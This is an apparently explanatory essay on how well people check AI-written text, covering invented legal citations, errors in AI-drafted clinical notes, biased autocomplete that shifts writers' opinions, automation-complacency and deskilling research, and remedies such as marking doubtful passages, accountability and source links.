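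In one reported error, an AI-drafted summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when the record had "moderate". Both words are medically plausible, so a doctor who didn't know the patient could have found the error only by opening the record.

Clinicians often correct details like this. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that they frequently changed names, medication doses and details of tests in AI-drafted notes, which a clinician may remember from the appointment or can look up quickly. This helps balance the simulation's results by showing that many professionals edit AI drafts rather than simply accepting them. But because the study examined edits, it couldn't count the errors that nobody corrected.

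### Sources that don't exist

Lawyers and people representing themselves have filed many court documents that cite cases a language model made up, although an invented source should be easier to catch than a missing symptom because anyone can look it up. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that deal with such material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in the database at the end of 2025. Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reported 2,334 in late November 2026.

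We can't use this count to work out what share of AI users fail to check their sources, because nobody knows how many filings people drafted with AI and checked properly. The count also doesn't include every false citation. With a few exceptions, the database covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). Charlotin told Robert that he didn't think there were that many cases, all things considered. Most of them involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), who may not know how to look up a case.

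In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers opposed a motion to dismiss a passenger's injury claim with a document that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the two lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, but ChatGPT had generated those too. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. However authentic the copies looked, they couldn't confirm that the cases were real, because they came from the same chatbot. A search of a legal database could have shown that the cases didn't exist.

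Lawyers don't always check AI-drafted text, even after a court has warned them. Scientific American describes an attorney whom the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned in April 2026. He knew how the tool could fail, because he had already learned that a precedent he cited was made up. He promised in a filing that it wouldn't happen again, but the next sentence of that filing cited more cases that did not exist.

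New cases in the database have fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, a pace that would bring it to about 200. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. If that is right, the decline is not evidence that people have become better at checking.

Some of the decline may also come from a change in the type of error. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a US appeals court, which said in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Anyone can detect an invented case by searching for its name, but to detect an invented quotation from a real case, someone has to open the judgment and look for the words. Courts probably miss more of these errors, and a database of court decisions can't include errors that no court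 noticed.

The Decoder reports on an audit in *The Lancet*, in which Maxim Topaz and colleagues scanned about 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to publications that don't exist. The rate of such references has risen more than twelvefold since 2023. This is better evidence of a growing problem than the legal count, because an increase in the number of papers can't explain a higher rate. These references got past the authors, and usually past reviewers and editors too. The audit can't show how many invented references authors removed before submitting their papers.

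Neither the audit nor the legal database compares experts with other people on the same text, so the evidence doesn't support Fortune's (2026) conclusion, drawn from the audit and other cases, that experts are no less likely to be fooled. But knowing a lot about AI doesn't guarantee that a person will check its output. Axios mentions a reporter covering AI who lost his job for publishing invented quotations in a story about an AI agent, and a book about AI and truth that contained several invented or misattributed quotations.

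### Suggestions that change what the writer says

A slanted suggestion can lead a writer to make a point they hadn't planned to make and leave out one they had, even if it contains no false statement. Bhat and colleagues interviewed people who had used an AI assistant to write about whether social media is good for society. The researchers had set up the assistant to be either positive or critical. They replayed each writing session on the screen and asked what the person had been thinking when each suggestion appeared.

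Most of these writers said they had checked the suggestions, by which they meant checking whether they agreed with them. One had intended to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Checking for agreement can stop a writer from endorsing something they reject, but it can't reveal that the assistant has chosen the subject. Two of the writers stopped reading the suggestions in full. One said this happened after about four sentences, a very short run of good performance compared with those in most research on complacency.

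Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment on the same question, 462 of them without AI. Writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. They seem to have used much of the time they saved on typing to read and judge the suggestions, so careless reading can't fully explain the assistant's influence on what they wrote.

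If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness or misinformation, the odds that the topic appeared in their text were 3.97 times as high. If 20% of people would otherwise mention a topic, this would raise the share to about 50%. In the text that people typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise 20% to about 29%. Some writers explained in the interviews that they had taken an idea from a suggestion and added an example from their own lives, or had written about a topic because they wanted to argue against a suggestion they disliked.

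Those odds probably overstate the assistant's influence, because its suggestions depended on what the writer had already typed. Someone who began writing about loneliness, for example, would see suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between the two assistants is more convincing. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, while people with the positive one wrote more about connecting with others around the world. Both assistants were deliberately biased, so an ordinary one may have a weaker or less consistent effect.

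Accurate suggestions without a deliberate slant can also affect what people write. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, 47 people wrote two pieces about a short story, one with an AI suggestion and one without. The researchers had checked the suggestions for mistakes, so the experiment measured how much people adopted and can't show which errors they would miss. The researchers compared every piece with the AI text for the same task, whether or not the writer had seen it. Those who had seen it used slightly more of the same words (an average overlap of 0.108 compared with 0.093, on a scale from 0 to 1). Their sentences also matched its positive or negative tone more often (0.092 compared with 0.040).

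These differences are small, and the researchers treat them as exploratory because they tested several measures. The effect came mostly from the task that showed people a complete answer, and was weaker in the one that offered only bullet points. Of the 37 people who said they had used the suggestion, 22 mentioned getting direction from it and 10 mentioned its wording, so a check for copied sentences would miss much of this influence.

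### Biased suggestions and warnings

Writing with a biased assistant can also change what people say they believe. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested this in two experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help, another received suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, and a third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Dolan (2026) describes the research in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

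Afterwards, people who had received the suggestions were closer to the AI's position than those who had written alone, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the content of the arguments doesn't fully explain the change. About 30% of those with the assistant hadn't accepted any of its words, and they too were closer to its position. This is rather surprising, because opponents of testing would seem especially likely to refuse suggestions in its favour.

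Few people noticed the bias in the AI's autocomplete suggestions. About three quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

The second experiment tested whether telling people about the AI's bias would reduce its effect on their opinions. The researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They warned some participants about the bias before the writing task and told others immediately afterwards. Opinions moved towards the AI's position in both groups, and neither message reduced the change. "Nothing helped", said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers,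 in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

The researchers measured opinions only in the short term, so the change may fade within days. A changed opinion is also not clearly an error, since a good argument can reasonably change someone's mind. But a writer who doesn't realise that the arguments all came from one side has no reason to look for opposing ones.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected the warning to work because similar messages have helped people resist misinformation. Interviews by Bhat and colleagues suggest why it might not. Someone who knows that an assistant is biased towards testing can still read each suggestion and sincerely agree with it. The bias lies largely in which arguments the assistant offers, and a writer who judges one sentence at a time doesn't see the arguments it leaves out.

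## Which lessons from cockpits and control rooms hold for writing assistants?

A pilot who doubts one altimeter can check another, but a writer has no second instrument to show which arguments an assistant has left out. Such differences limit how much of the older research applies to writing. The table describes typical cases, and a particular plant or piece of writing may differ.

| | Airliner cockpit | Process control room | AI writing assistant |
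|---|---|---|---|
| What the person watches | Flight path, speed, automation modes | Temperatures, pressures, flows, alarms | Suggested sentences or whole drafts |
| When they check | Throughout the flight | Throughout the shift | When a suggestion or draft appears |
| How often the system fails | Very rarely | Rarely | Anything from rarely to often, depending on the model and task |
| Independent readings | Duplicate instruments, charts, a second pilot | Separate sensors, colleagues out in the plant | Memory, records and sources, mostly outside the document |
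| Time pressure | Sometimes seconds | Seconds to hours | Usually only a deadline |
| Undoing a mistake | Often impossible | Sometimes possible | Easy until the text goes out |
| Training | Months, then regular simulator checks | Months, with some simulator practice | A short video or nothing |
| Accountability | Licences and accident investigations | Employer and regulator | The writer answers for the text, but few people investigate errors |
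| Stability of behaviour | Fixed between approved updates | Fixed between changes to the plant | Varies from one request to the next, and changes when the developer updates the model |

A writer has more time than a pilot and can delete a bad sentence, but has less training and fewer independent readings to check against. Rismani and colleagues add that developers keep updating and retraining these systems, so a user's mental model can go out of date. They also note that an aircraft leaving its flight path is a well-defined hazard, while people may disagree about whether a suggestion has distorted the writer's meaning. Such distortion can build up over many small accepted suggestions, none of which looks like a failure.

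### How often the machine fails

The experiments differ widely in failure rate as well as in setting. In the 1993 flight simulation on complacency, the more reliable version of the automatic routine missed two of the 16 engine malfunctions in each ten-minute block, or about 12%. The 1996 follow-up had one failure in a whole session. In the cover-letter experiment, 40% of suggestions contained a mistake.

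These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 12% is a share of malfunctions, and the engine ran normally much of the time, while the 40% is a share of everything the assistant offered. Counting failures over 20 minutes gives a fairer comparison. A participant with the more reliable routine in 1993 would have met four failures, while someone writing a 300-word letter asked for suggestions about 21 times and so had about 42 faulty sentences on the screen.

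It is unclear whether the mistakes these writers accepted count as complacency in the older sense. The high failure rate doesn't rule this out. The 1993 experiment also had a less reliable routine, which missed seven of 16 malfunctions (44%), and the people who used it were part of a group that caught only a third of the failures overall. But they had to look away from one task to check the gauges for another, whereas the writers were choosing the sentences that contained the faulty words and had encountered mistakes from the start.

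The older sense of "complacency" also requires evidence that people checked less than they should have. A check is worthwhile when the chance of failure times the loss exceeds the effort. By that rule, reading a suggestion carefully is worthwhile if the loss from a missed mistake is more than two and a half times the effort of reading. A real job application would easily meet that condition, but a letter that no employer will read might not. Rismani and colleagues didn't measure how closely people read, so "incomplete checking" describes their result better than "complacency".

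Someone using a good assistant today is probably in a situation closer to that of the participants in the 1996 experiment, at least for invented facts, which may turn up once in several letters. About half of the busy participants in that experiment caught the single failure. That rate doesn't predict how often people would catch errors in writing, because the participants had gauges that displayed the fault, and nothing in a letter marks which claims are false.

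### Attention, good output and warnings

The finding that attention drifts to competing work probably holds for writing. People in the 1993 experiment caught nearly every failure when they had only the engine to watch, but a writer always has something else to do. In interviews by Rismani and colleagues, participants most often said they used suggestions when they didn't know what to write next or needed to link two ideas. A writer in that position is thinking about the missing idea and has no intended sentence to compare with the suggestion.

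Writers also look at the same words whether they are composing or checking, so they can stop checking without looking away. A direct test would compare people writing a letter with people who only had to judge the same suggestions. If the second group accepted far fewer mistakes, competition for attention would be the likely reason.

People probably also check less after a run of good output, although the laboratory evidence is not very consistent. In the Berlin study, checking hardly declined during two hours of correct diagnoses, but one writer interviewed by Bhat and colleagues soon stopped reading suggestions in full.

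This problem could be worse in writing, because a mistake may never come to light. The Berlin simulation soon exposed a wrong repair, but an applicant who hears nothing from an employer won't know whether a false claim in their application letter was the reason. Suppose 10 of an assistant's 100 factual claims are wrong and the writer notices four. The writer will think only four were wrong and will count the six missed errors as further reasons to trust the assistant.

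In writing, as in the Berlin experiments, being told that a system makes errors also has a different effect from encountering an error. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned people about biased suggestions, but the warnings did not reduce the change in their opinions. Encountering errors may help writers less than it helped the Berlin students, however. The attorney in Alabama cited more invented cases after he had already been caught citing one. A writer who has corrected several wrong verbs may also have learned to watch only for wrong verbs.

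### Do skills fade when a machine takes over?

Bainbridge's claim that unused skills deteriorate is easier to test in cockpits, where pilots have used automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with various automatic systems switched on or off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, 73% of it in aircraft with a flight management computer, which handles much of the navigation.

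The pilots still flew well by hand, though only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot which way to steer) off. On the approach to the airport and during the landing approach, they kept to their assigned course, height and speed about as well by hand as with automation, with no statistically significant difference.

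The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. None of them practised navigating by radio beacon, the older method, and only one completed the procedure without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe height. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the radio correctly, so they still knew how to operate the equipment. The serious errors came from failing to consult the chart, work out where the aircraft was and decide what to do next.

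Casner and colleagues also secretly turned off the system that would have warned pilots of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. When the altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but only 11 visibly compared it with the other altimeters, which were working. Twelve pilots strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned height, including all five who made no visible comparison. The pilots' difficulty therefore came after they had noticed something odd. Those who had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better, perhaps because they had practised only a few familiar failures.

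The experiment didn't test the same pilots earlier or compare them with pilots who had flown without automation, so it can't measure how much skill anyone lost. The more often pilots' thoughts strayed from the flight, the more navigation errors they tended to make (r = 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills by following what the computer is doing and lose them when they let their minds wander. The correlation fits this, but people whose minds wander may also navigate worse for other reasons.

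If the pattern holds for writing, people who use AI for years should keep their typing and spelling skills better than their ability to plan an argument or notice that a claim needs a source. Writers need those last two abilities to oversee an assistant.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen, and the doctors then used it on some days and worked without it on others. When working without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after.

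That is a large fall in a measure that matters to patients. But the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland had suspended a screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues list this increase as a possible confounding factor. They also had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. The fall remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex.

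Another figure in their paper gives more reason for doubt. With AI switched on, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the 28.4% from before AI arrived. Randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points on average, so one would expect a rate closer to 36%. The doctors may have become less careful in all their examinations, with or without AI. The heavier workload or different patients may also have lowered detection generally, in which case part of the fall was not due to lost skill.

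*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence on how clinicians perform without AI after using it. A Norwegian trial has since produced a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

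| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after using AI than before. But the figures for the experienced doctors are consistent with a fall of about five percentage points, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. AI also hadn't helped these doctors. If they mostly ignored its markings, they had little chance to become dependent on them.

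Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of timing. When researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If so, the Polish doctors may have temporarily searched less carefully without losing the ability to find polyps. The Berlin students also kept their ability to diagnose faults after two hours with an aid.

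### Practising writing with AI

The evidence on writing so far is more about learning than forgetting. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave 2,238 people a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words. Some then practised by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles, some practised alone, and some didn't practise. Finally, everyone rewrote a new letter without AI.

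Participants who practised with AI typed about a quarter as many characters during practice as those who practised alone, but wrote better letters afterwards, by 0.38 standard deviations. The advantage was just as large a day later. Other people then read pairs of letters and chose which applicant they would rather interview. They picked the AI group's letters 54% of the time and those of the group that practised alone 50% of the time.

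In a later experiment, people who only read a letter the AI had revised improved as much as those who practised with the tool. Lira and colleagues conclude that people can learn from AI's examples. This is good evidence against the view that less effort always means less learning. But people who practised alone did no better the next day than people who hadn't practised at all, so they were a weak comparison for the AI group. The raters also scored the letters on the same five principles the tool applied. Nobody had to find a false claim, and one day is too short to show how years of use would affect a competent writer.

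*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) is consistent with this conclusion. In a first session, students with access to AI wrote essays that were 0.34 standard deviations better. The effect on quality was still positive in a second session, when their essays no longer showed traces of AI.

Results from other subjects are less encouraging. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems and gave some of them a chatbot, then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of two experiments, with 585 people, those who had used the chatbot solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked without it. People who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. These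 two groups chose how to use the chatbot, so other differences between them may have contributed to the gap, although they had done about equally well on a test beforehand.

The participants received the same pay however many problems they solved, and Liu and colleagues argue that some of the effect was reduced persistence. Someone who gives up on a fraction problem after ten minutes with a chatbot may still know how to solve it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) similarly cautions that this and other recent experiments don't by themselves establish lasting skill loss. In one of the others, programmers who used AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library.

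AI helped with letters and did harm with fractions, perhaps because a polished letter shows the qualities a writer is trying to learn, while the answer to a fraction problem doesn't show how to reach it. This suggests that writers could pick up good style from an assistant without getting any practice in the fact-checking that oversight requires. Skills that writers hand over completely will probably fade, as the pilots' navigation skills seem to have done, but nobody has yet followed regular users of writing assistants for long enough to find out.

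### The half-hour limit and sudden takeovers

Bainbridge drew on Mackworth's research for the claim that people can keep their attention on something for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. That limit probably doesn't carry over well to writing. In the cover-letter experiment, participants asked for suggestions about once a minute, read them and chose, and finished within 20 minutes. Writers also set their own pace and can reread a sentence, whereas Mackworth's participants had to notice a brief double step of a pointer as it happened.

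People who review long AI-drafted documents are closer to the watchers in Mackworth's experiments, since they may read many pages without finding an error. They can get tired, but they can take a break without missing anything, so there is no reason to expect the decline to begin after half an hour.

Lessons about taking over suddenly under time pressure also apply poorly to writing assistants. When an autopilot disconnects, the aircraft keeps moving, and a pilot who responds clumsily can make things worse within seconds. A writer whose assistant stops working may have only ten minutes before a deadline, but the draft doesn't change while they think.

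Something like a takeover can happen later, though. In an interview, a job applicant may have to explain a sentence that the assistant wrote and the applicant only skimmed. Like an operator who has just taken over, the applicant has to respond at once, without the thinking they would have done if they had written the sentence.

### Failing obviously

Bainbridge said that automatic systems must fail obviously, which is harder to achieve with language models. She noted that "graceful degradation", getting worse gradually instead of breaking down, was supposed to be an advantage of people over machines. She argued against copying it in computers because gradual failures are harder to notice.

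An automatic controller can hide a failing pump by opening a valve further, but only until the valve is fully open. No such limit exposes an invented percentage, because a language model's false sentences are as well written as its true ones. As models improve, they also make fewer of the visible mistakes that might make a reader suspicious. To make its failures obvious, an assistant would have to do something like leave a blank where it has no evidence for a number.

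### Checking a system that knows more

Writing assistants can also create a different form of the task Bainbridge called "impossible", checking a computer that makes better decisions than the person monitoring it. Someone who uses an assistant to write in a foreign language, or to explain a law they have never read, may be asking for help because they can't judge the result. People writing about their own careers don't have this problem, since they know best what happened.

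Bainbridge thought a monitor could only judge whether the output looks acceptable. That is a particularly weak test for a language model, because its developers trained it to produce text that resembles acceptable text. Unlike the operator, however, a writer can take an hour to read the law or ask a native speaker. This makes checking possible, although it may take more time than the assistant saved. Writers still can't check the output if they can't find a source or can't understand the one they find.

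Mica Endsley, known for her work on situation awareness, restated the problem for AI as five ironies in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). AI is still not intelligent enough for many of its intended uses. As it becomes more intelligent and adaptive, people are less able to understand it. As it becomes more capable, they get worse at compensating for its shortcomings. Its limits and biases are also harder to see when it is more intelligent. The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is for people to judge whether it is trustworthy.

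The last of these fits the evidence on fluent text well. The first holds less well now than it did in 2023, at least for drafting ordinary prose. Her second irony matters most for teaching people how an assistant works, because if it is right, a short explanation will cover less and less of what determines the output. But her argument is conceptual, and people don't always need to understand a system to check its work. For example, a reader can look up a citation without knowing anything about the model that wrote it.

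*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) uses the older research to explain why generative AI tools sometimes fail to save time. It gives four reasons: people's work shifts from producing to evaluating, the tools reorganise work in unhelpful ways, they interrupt people, and they tend to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. Bainbridge had similarly written that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

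In the writing logs that Bhat and colleagues analysed, an assistant saved people little time, which is consistent with the shift to evaluating. It is less certain whether the hard parts of writing become harder. An applicant whose assistant fixes the grammar has more time to think about whether each claim is true, but may spend it on something else, as Casner's pilots seem to have done when the computer took over navigation.

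### Do laboratory findings appear in real work?

Some researchers doubt that the laboratory findings apply even to control rooms. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on the effects of automating more of a task. With more automation, people performed better and had less work as long as the automation worked, but they performed worse when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls.

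Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for this trade-off among professional operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) that they had not found it. They think designers shouldn't assume that results from simplified tasks will hold in complex work.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. They criticised the choice of automation and the measure of operators' awareness of the situation, and thought the sample might have been too small to detect an effect. They also noted that the operators' own ratings did fit the trade-off. These objections are serious, and a single experiment that finds no effect is weak evidence that none exists. But Jamieson and Skraaning identified a real gap between laboratory studies and professional work, because professional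 operators have procedures, colleagues and years of experience that students in a laboratory lack. These advantages don't fully protect them, since qualified air traffic controllers have also missed conflicts when a reliable aid failed.

The gap between students in a laboratory and professional operators may matter less for writing. A student who has practised for a few hours on an unfamiliar program, works alone and loses little by making a mistake is much more like a person using a writing assistant at home than like a nuclear plant operator. The laboratory results could therefore apply better to writers than to the professionals whose work they were meant to explain. If the trade-off holds for writing, an assistant that drafts a whole letter should save more time than one that suggests single sentences, but leave the writer worse at catching its errors. Researchers could test this by planting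 the same false claims in the text each one produces.

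## What does make people check AI text better?

Someone who checked every word of an AI draft against a source would lose most of the time the assistant had saved. Better checking therefore means spending effort where it is likely to prevent harm. The earlier rule for monitoring a machine assumed that a check always reveals a failure, but a careful reader can still miss an error in a draft, so the rule needs one more term. Let p be the chance that a passage contains an error, d the chance that a check catches it, L the cost if nobody does, and c the cost of the check. Checking pays when

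p × d × L > c

Suppose a statement in a report has a 2% chance of being wrong, looking it up would expose the error 70% of the time, and a missed error would cause 500 minutes of trouble later. Checking the statement saves an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × 500 = 7 minutes, so a check that takes 3 minutes is worthwhile. If a better model lowers the chance of an error to 0.5%, the same check saves only 1.75 minutes and is no longer worthwhile. A 3-minute check breaks even at an error rate of about 0.86%. As Moray argued, someone who rarely checks a reliable machine may be behaving sensibly.

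Checking can also do harm. If the writer wrongly "corrects" one sound statement in 20, and each wrong correction loses 20 minutes, the average saving falls by about a minute. The rule is also hard to use, because writers don't know the error rate and may think they are better at spotting errors than they are. A missed error often harms somebody else, such as a patient who follows bad advice, so the loss that influences the writer is smaller than the real one.

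Each of the remedies in the table works on a different part of the rule.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Marking doubtful passages | Separates passages with a high p from those with a low p | Unmarked errors may get less attention |
| Accountability | Makes the checker bear more of L | People can get the blame for errors they had no means of catching |
| A forced pause, or answering first | Raises d | Takes time and annoys people |
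| Links to sources | Lowers c and raises d | A link can make a false claim look supported |
| A second reader or automated checker | Raises d | Each checker may rely on the other |
| Practice with failures, or lessons on where a system fails | Corrects the user's estimate of p | Takes training time and can go out of date |

### Marking the doubtful passages

A user who hears that an aid is right 80% of the time still doesn't know whether to believe its current answer. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, suggested that this partly explains why people misjudge how far to trust such aids. They tested an aid that advised pilots on ice building up on an aircraft. Some pilots knew only its overall reliability, while others also saw an updated confidence level each time. The second group had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse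 an action that wasn't working.

The same idea could save a writer a lot of time. Suppose a report contains 100 statements, two of them wrong, and the other figures are as before. The assistant marks ten statements as doubtful. The table compares checking all 100 statements with checking only the marked ten, first when the marks cover 1.6 of the two errors on average, then when they are placed at random.

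| | Minutes spent checking | Errors caught, on average | Net minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 100 statements | 300 | 1.4 | 400 |
| Check ten well-marked statements | 30 | 1.12 | 530 |
| Check ten randomly marked statements | 30 | 0.14 | 40 |

Good marks save the most time, although they let through slightly more errors than a full check. If a missed error mattered ten times as much, checking everything would be better. Random marks are much worse than a full check, and writers who rely on them may not realise it.

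Experiments with generated text have given mixed results. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti et al., 2023), people researched products with a search tool based on a language model and relied too much on its wrong answers. In a second experiment, users who saw colour-coded highlights on information that might be wrong spotted considerably more of the errors and made more accurate decisions. The highlights had little effect on most other measures.

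Whether highlighting helps depends on what it is based on. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested two kinds of highlighting on AI-written code with 30 programmers. Highlighting the parts most likely to need editing made the programmers faster and their edits more targeted, but highlighting the parts the language model had given a low probability was no better than no highlighting. A model may give a word a low probability just because several other words would also have worked, and it can give a high probability to something false.

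*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested highlights in work much closer to editing an AI draft. In the main part of the study, 24 professional translators corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. One group saw no highlights. For a second group, software trained on human judgements of errors chose the passages to highlight. A third group saw highlights where the translation model was uncertain. The fourth saw highlights on passages that at least two of three other professionals had changed, which is about as good as highlights could be.

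No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. Highlights sped up the work into Italian but had little effect on the work into Dutch. Most translators with highlights were slower on the medical texts and faster on the social media posts than in a later task without highlights. Human-made highlights had only modestly different effects from automated ones, so more accurate highlights may not be enough to make highlighting useful. However, the study had only three translators for each kind of highlight in each language, and they differed so much in speed that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

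One drawback of marking doubtful text is that readers have to process the marks. Sarti and colleagues found that editing took longer when more of the text was highlighted. Marking half a letter as doubtful gives the writer very little information, and someone who checks a few marks and finds nothing wrong may start to ignore them.

When nothing marks the doubtful parts of a text, readers have to find them themselves. In *U-Lens* (2026), people reading long AI answers became suspicious when the text conflicted with what they already knew, contradicted itself, or packed many details closely together. Those who lacked background knowledge tended to be unsure about everything. Some found it hard to say how much of a passage they doubted, and one reader of a historical text wasn't sure "whether I was actually uncertain about this part".

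These cues can help, but a reader who doesn't know the facts will find none of them in a simple sentence with a single invented figure. Marks are most valuable for this kind of error, if the assistant can detect it. An assistant could compare each claim with the writer's CV and mark those it can't find there. This seems more promising than prompting the model for a confidence rating.

### Answering for the result

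If writers check too little because someone else would suffer from their errors, holding them accountable should help. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability with 181 people who used an automated aid in a simulated flight task. People made fewer automation bias errors when they expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they expected to account for their speed.

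A manager who tells staff they are responsible for what they send, but measures how many messages they answer in an hour, makes them accountable for speed as well as accuracy. The experiment suggests that this could undo some of the benefit, although it didn't test the two kinds of accountability together.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a smaller experiment with a similar result. Fifty-two students had to identify combatants in pictures with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. These students seem to have compensated for the aid's mistakes, perhaps by looking more carefully at the pictures.

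Mosier and colleagues also varied accountability in their experiment with airline pilots, but among these professionals it made no significant difference to performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation, however, were more careful to compare the automation with other information. It is hard to tell which caused which, because the researchers found this pattern afterwards, and a pilot who had just checked everything might be more inclined to report feeling accountable.

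The manipulation may have failed because airline pilots already answer for every flight, and a researcher in a simulator can't make them feel much more accountable. Students start with almost no responsibility, so making them accountable can have a larger effect. If so, accountability should help most where people have the least of it, as in routine messages and internal reports, and writers in the cover-letter experiment might have checked better if an employer were going to read their letters.

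Accountability doesn't help a person who can't find the error. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A doctor who has one minute to approve each drafted reply risks becoming one. Being caught once also didn't make the attorney in Alabama check his citations.

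### Pausing, or answering first

People who see an answer before they have thought about the question have nothing of their own to compare it with. One remedy is to make them wait for the answer or commit to their own first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several versions of this with 199 people, who chose healthier ingredients for meals with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's advice and could then change their minds. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, or to request it.

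People under these conditions followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice with an explanation, though they still followed some of it. They also disliked the designs, and gave the worst ratings to those that reduced overreliance the most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, though they may have needed the help least.

People can accept fewer wrong AI answers without getting better at spotting them. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists interpreted X-ray images with AI advice. Those who recorded a provisional opinion first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. This seems to be what signal detection theory calls a change of criterion, meaning that they were more reluctant to agree with the AI but no better at telling when it was right. They were also less likely to want a colleague's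 opinion when they disagreed with the AI, so committing to an answer may have made them reluctant to give it up. Recording an opinion first did not make them take longer overall.

A compulsory pause would not suit short suggestions. Writers in the cover-letter experiment asked for suggestions about 21 times, so a 30-second wait each time would have taken more than ten of their 20 minutes. A writer requesting a whole draft could more easily take two minutes beforehand to list the points it should make. Comparing the draft with the list could reveal omissions or changes of emphasis that are hard to notice by reading the draft alone. Physicians deferred more when they read an explanation before making up their own minds, which also suggests that the order matters. But nobody seems to have tested whether such a list helps writers catch planted omissions.

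### Links to sources

A link to the right page shortens the check, so it can make checking worthwhile even when errors are rare. In the example with an error rate of 0.5%, the check was worth 1.75 minutes but took three. If a link cuts that to one minute, the check is worth the time it takes.

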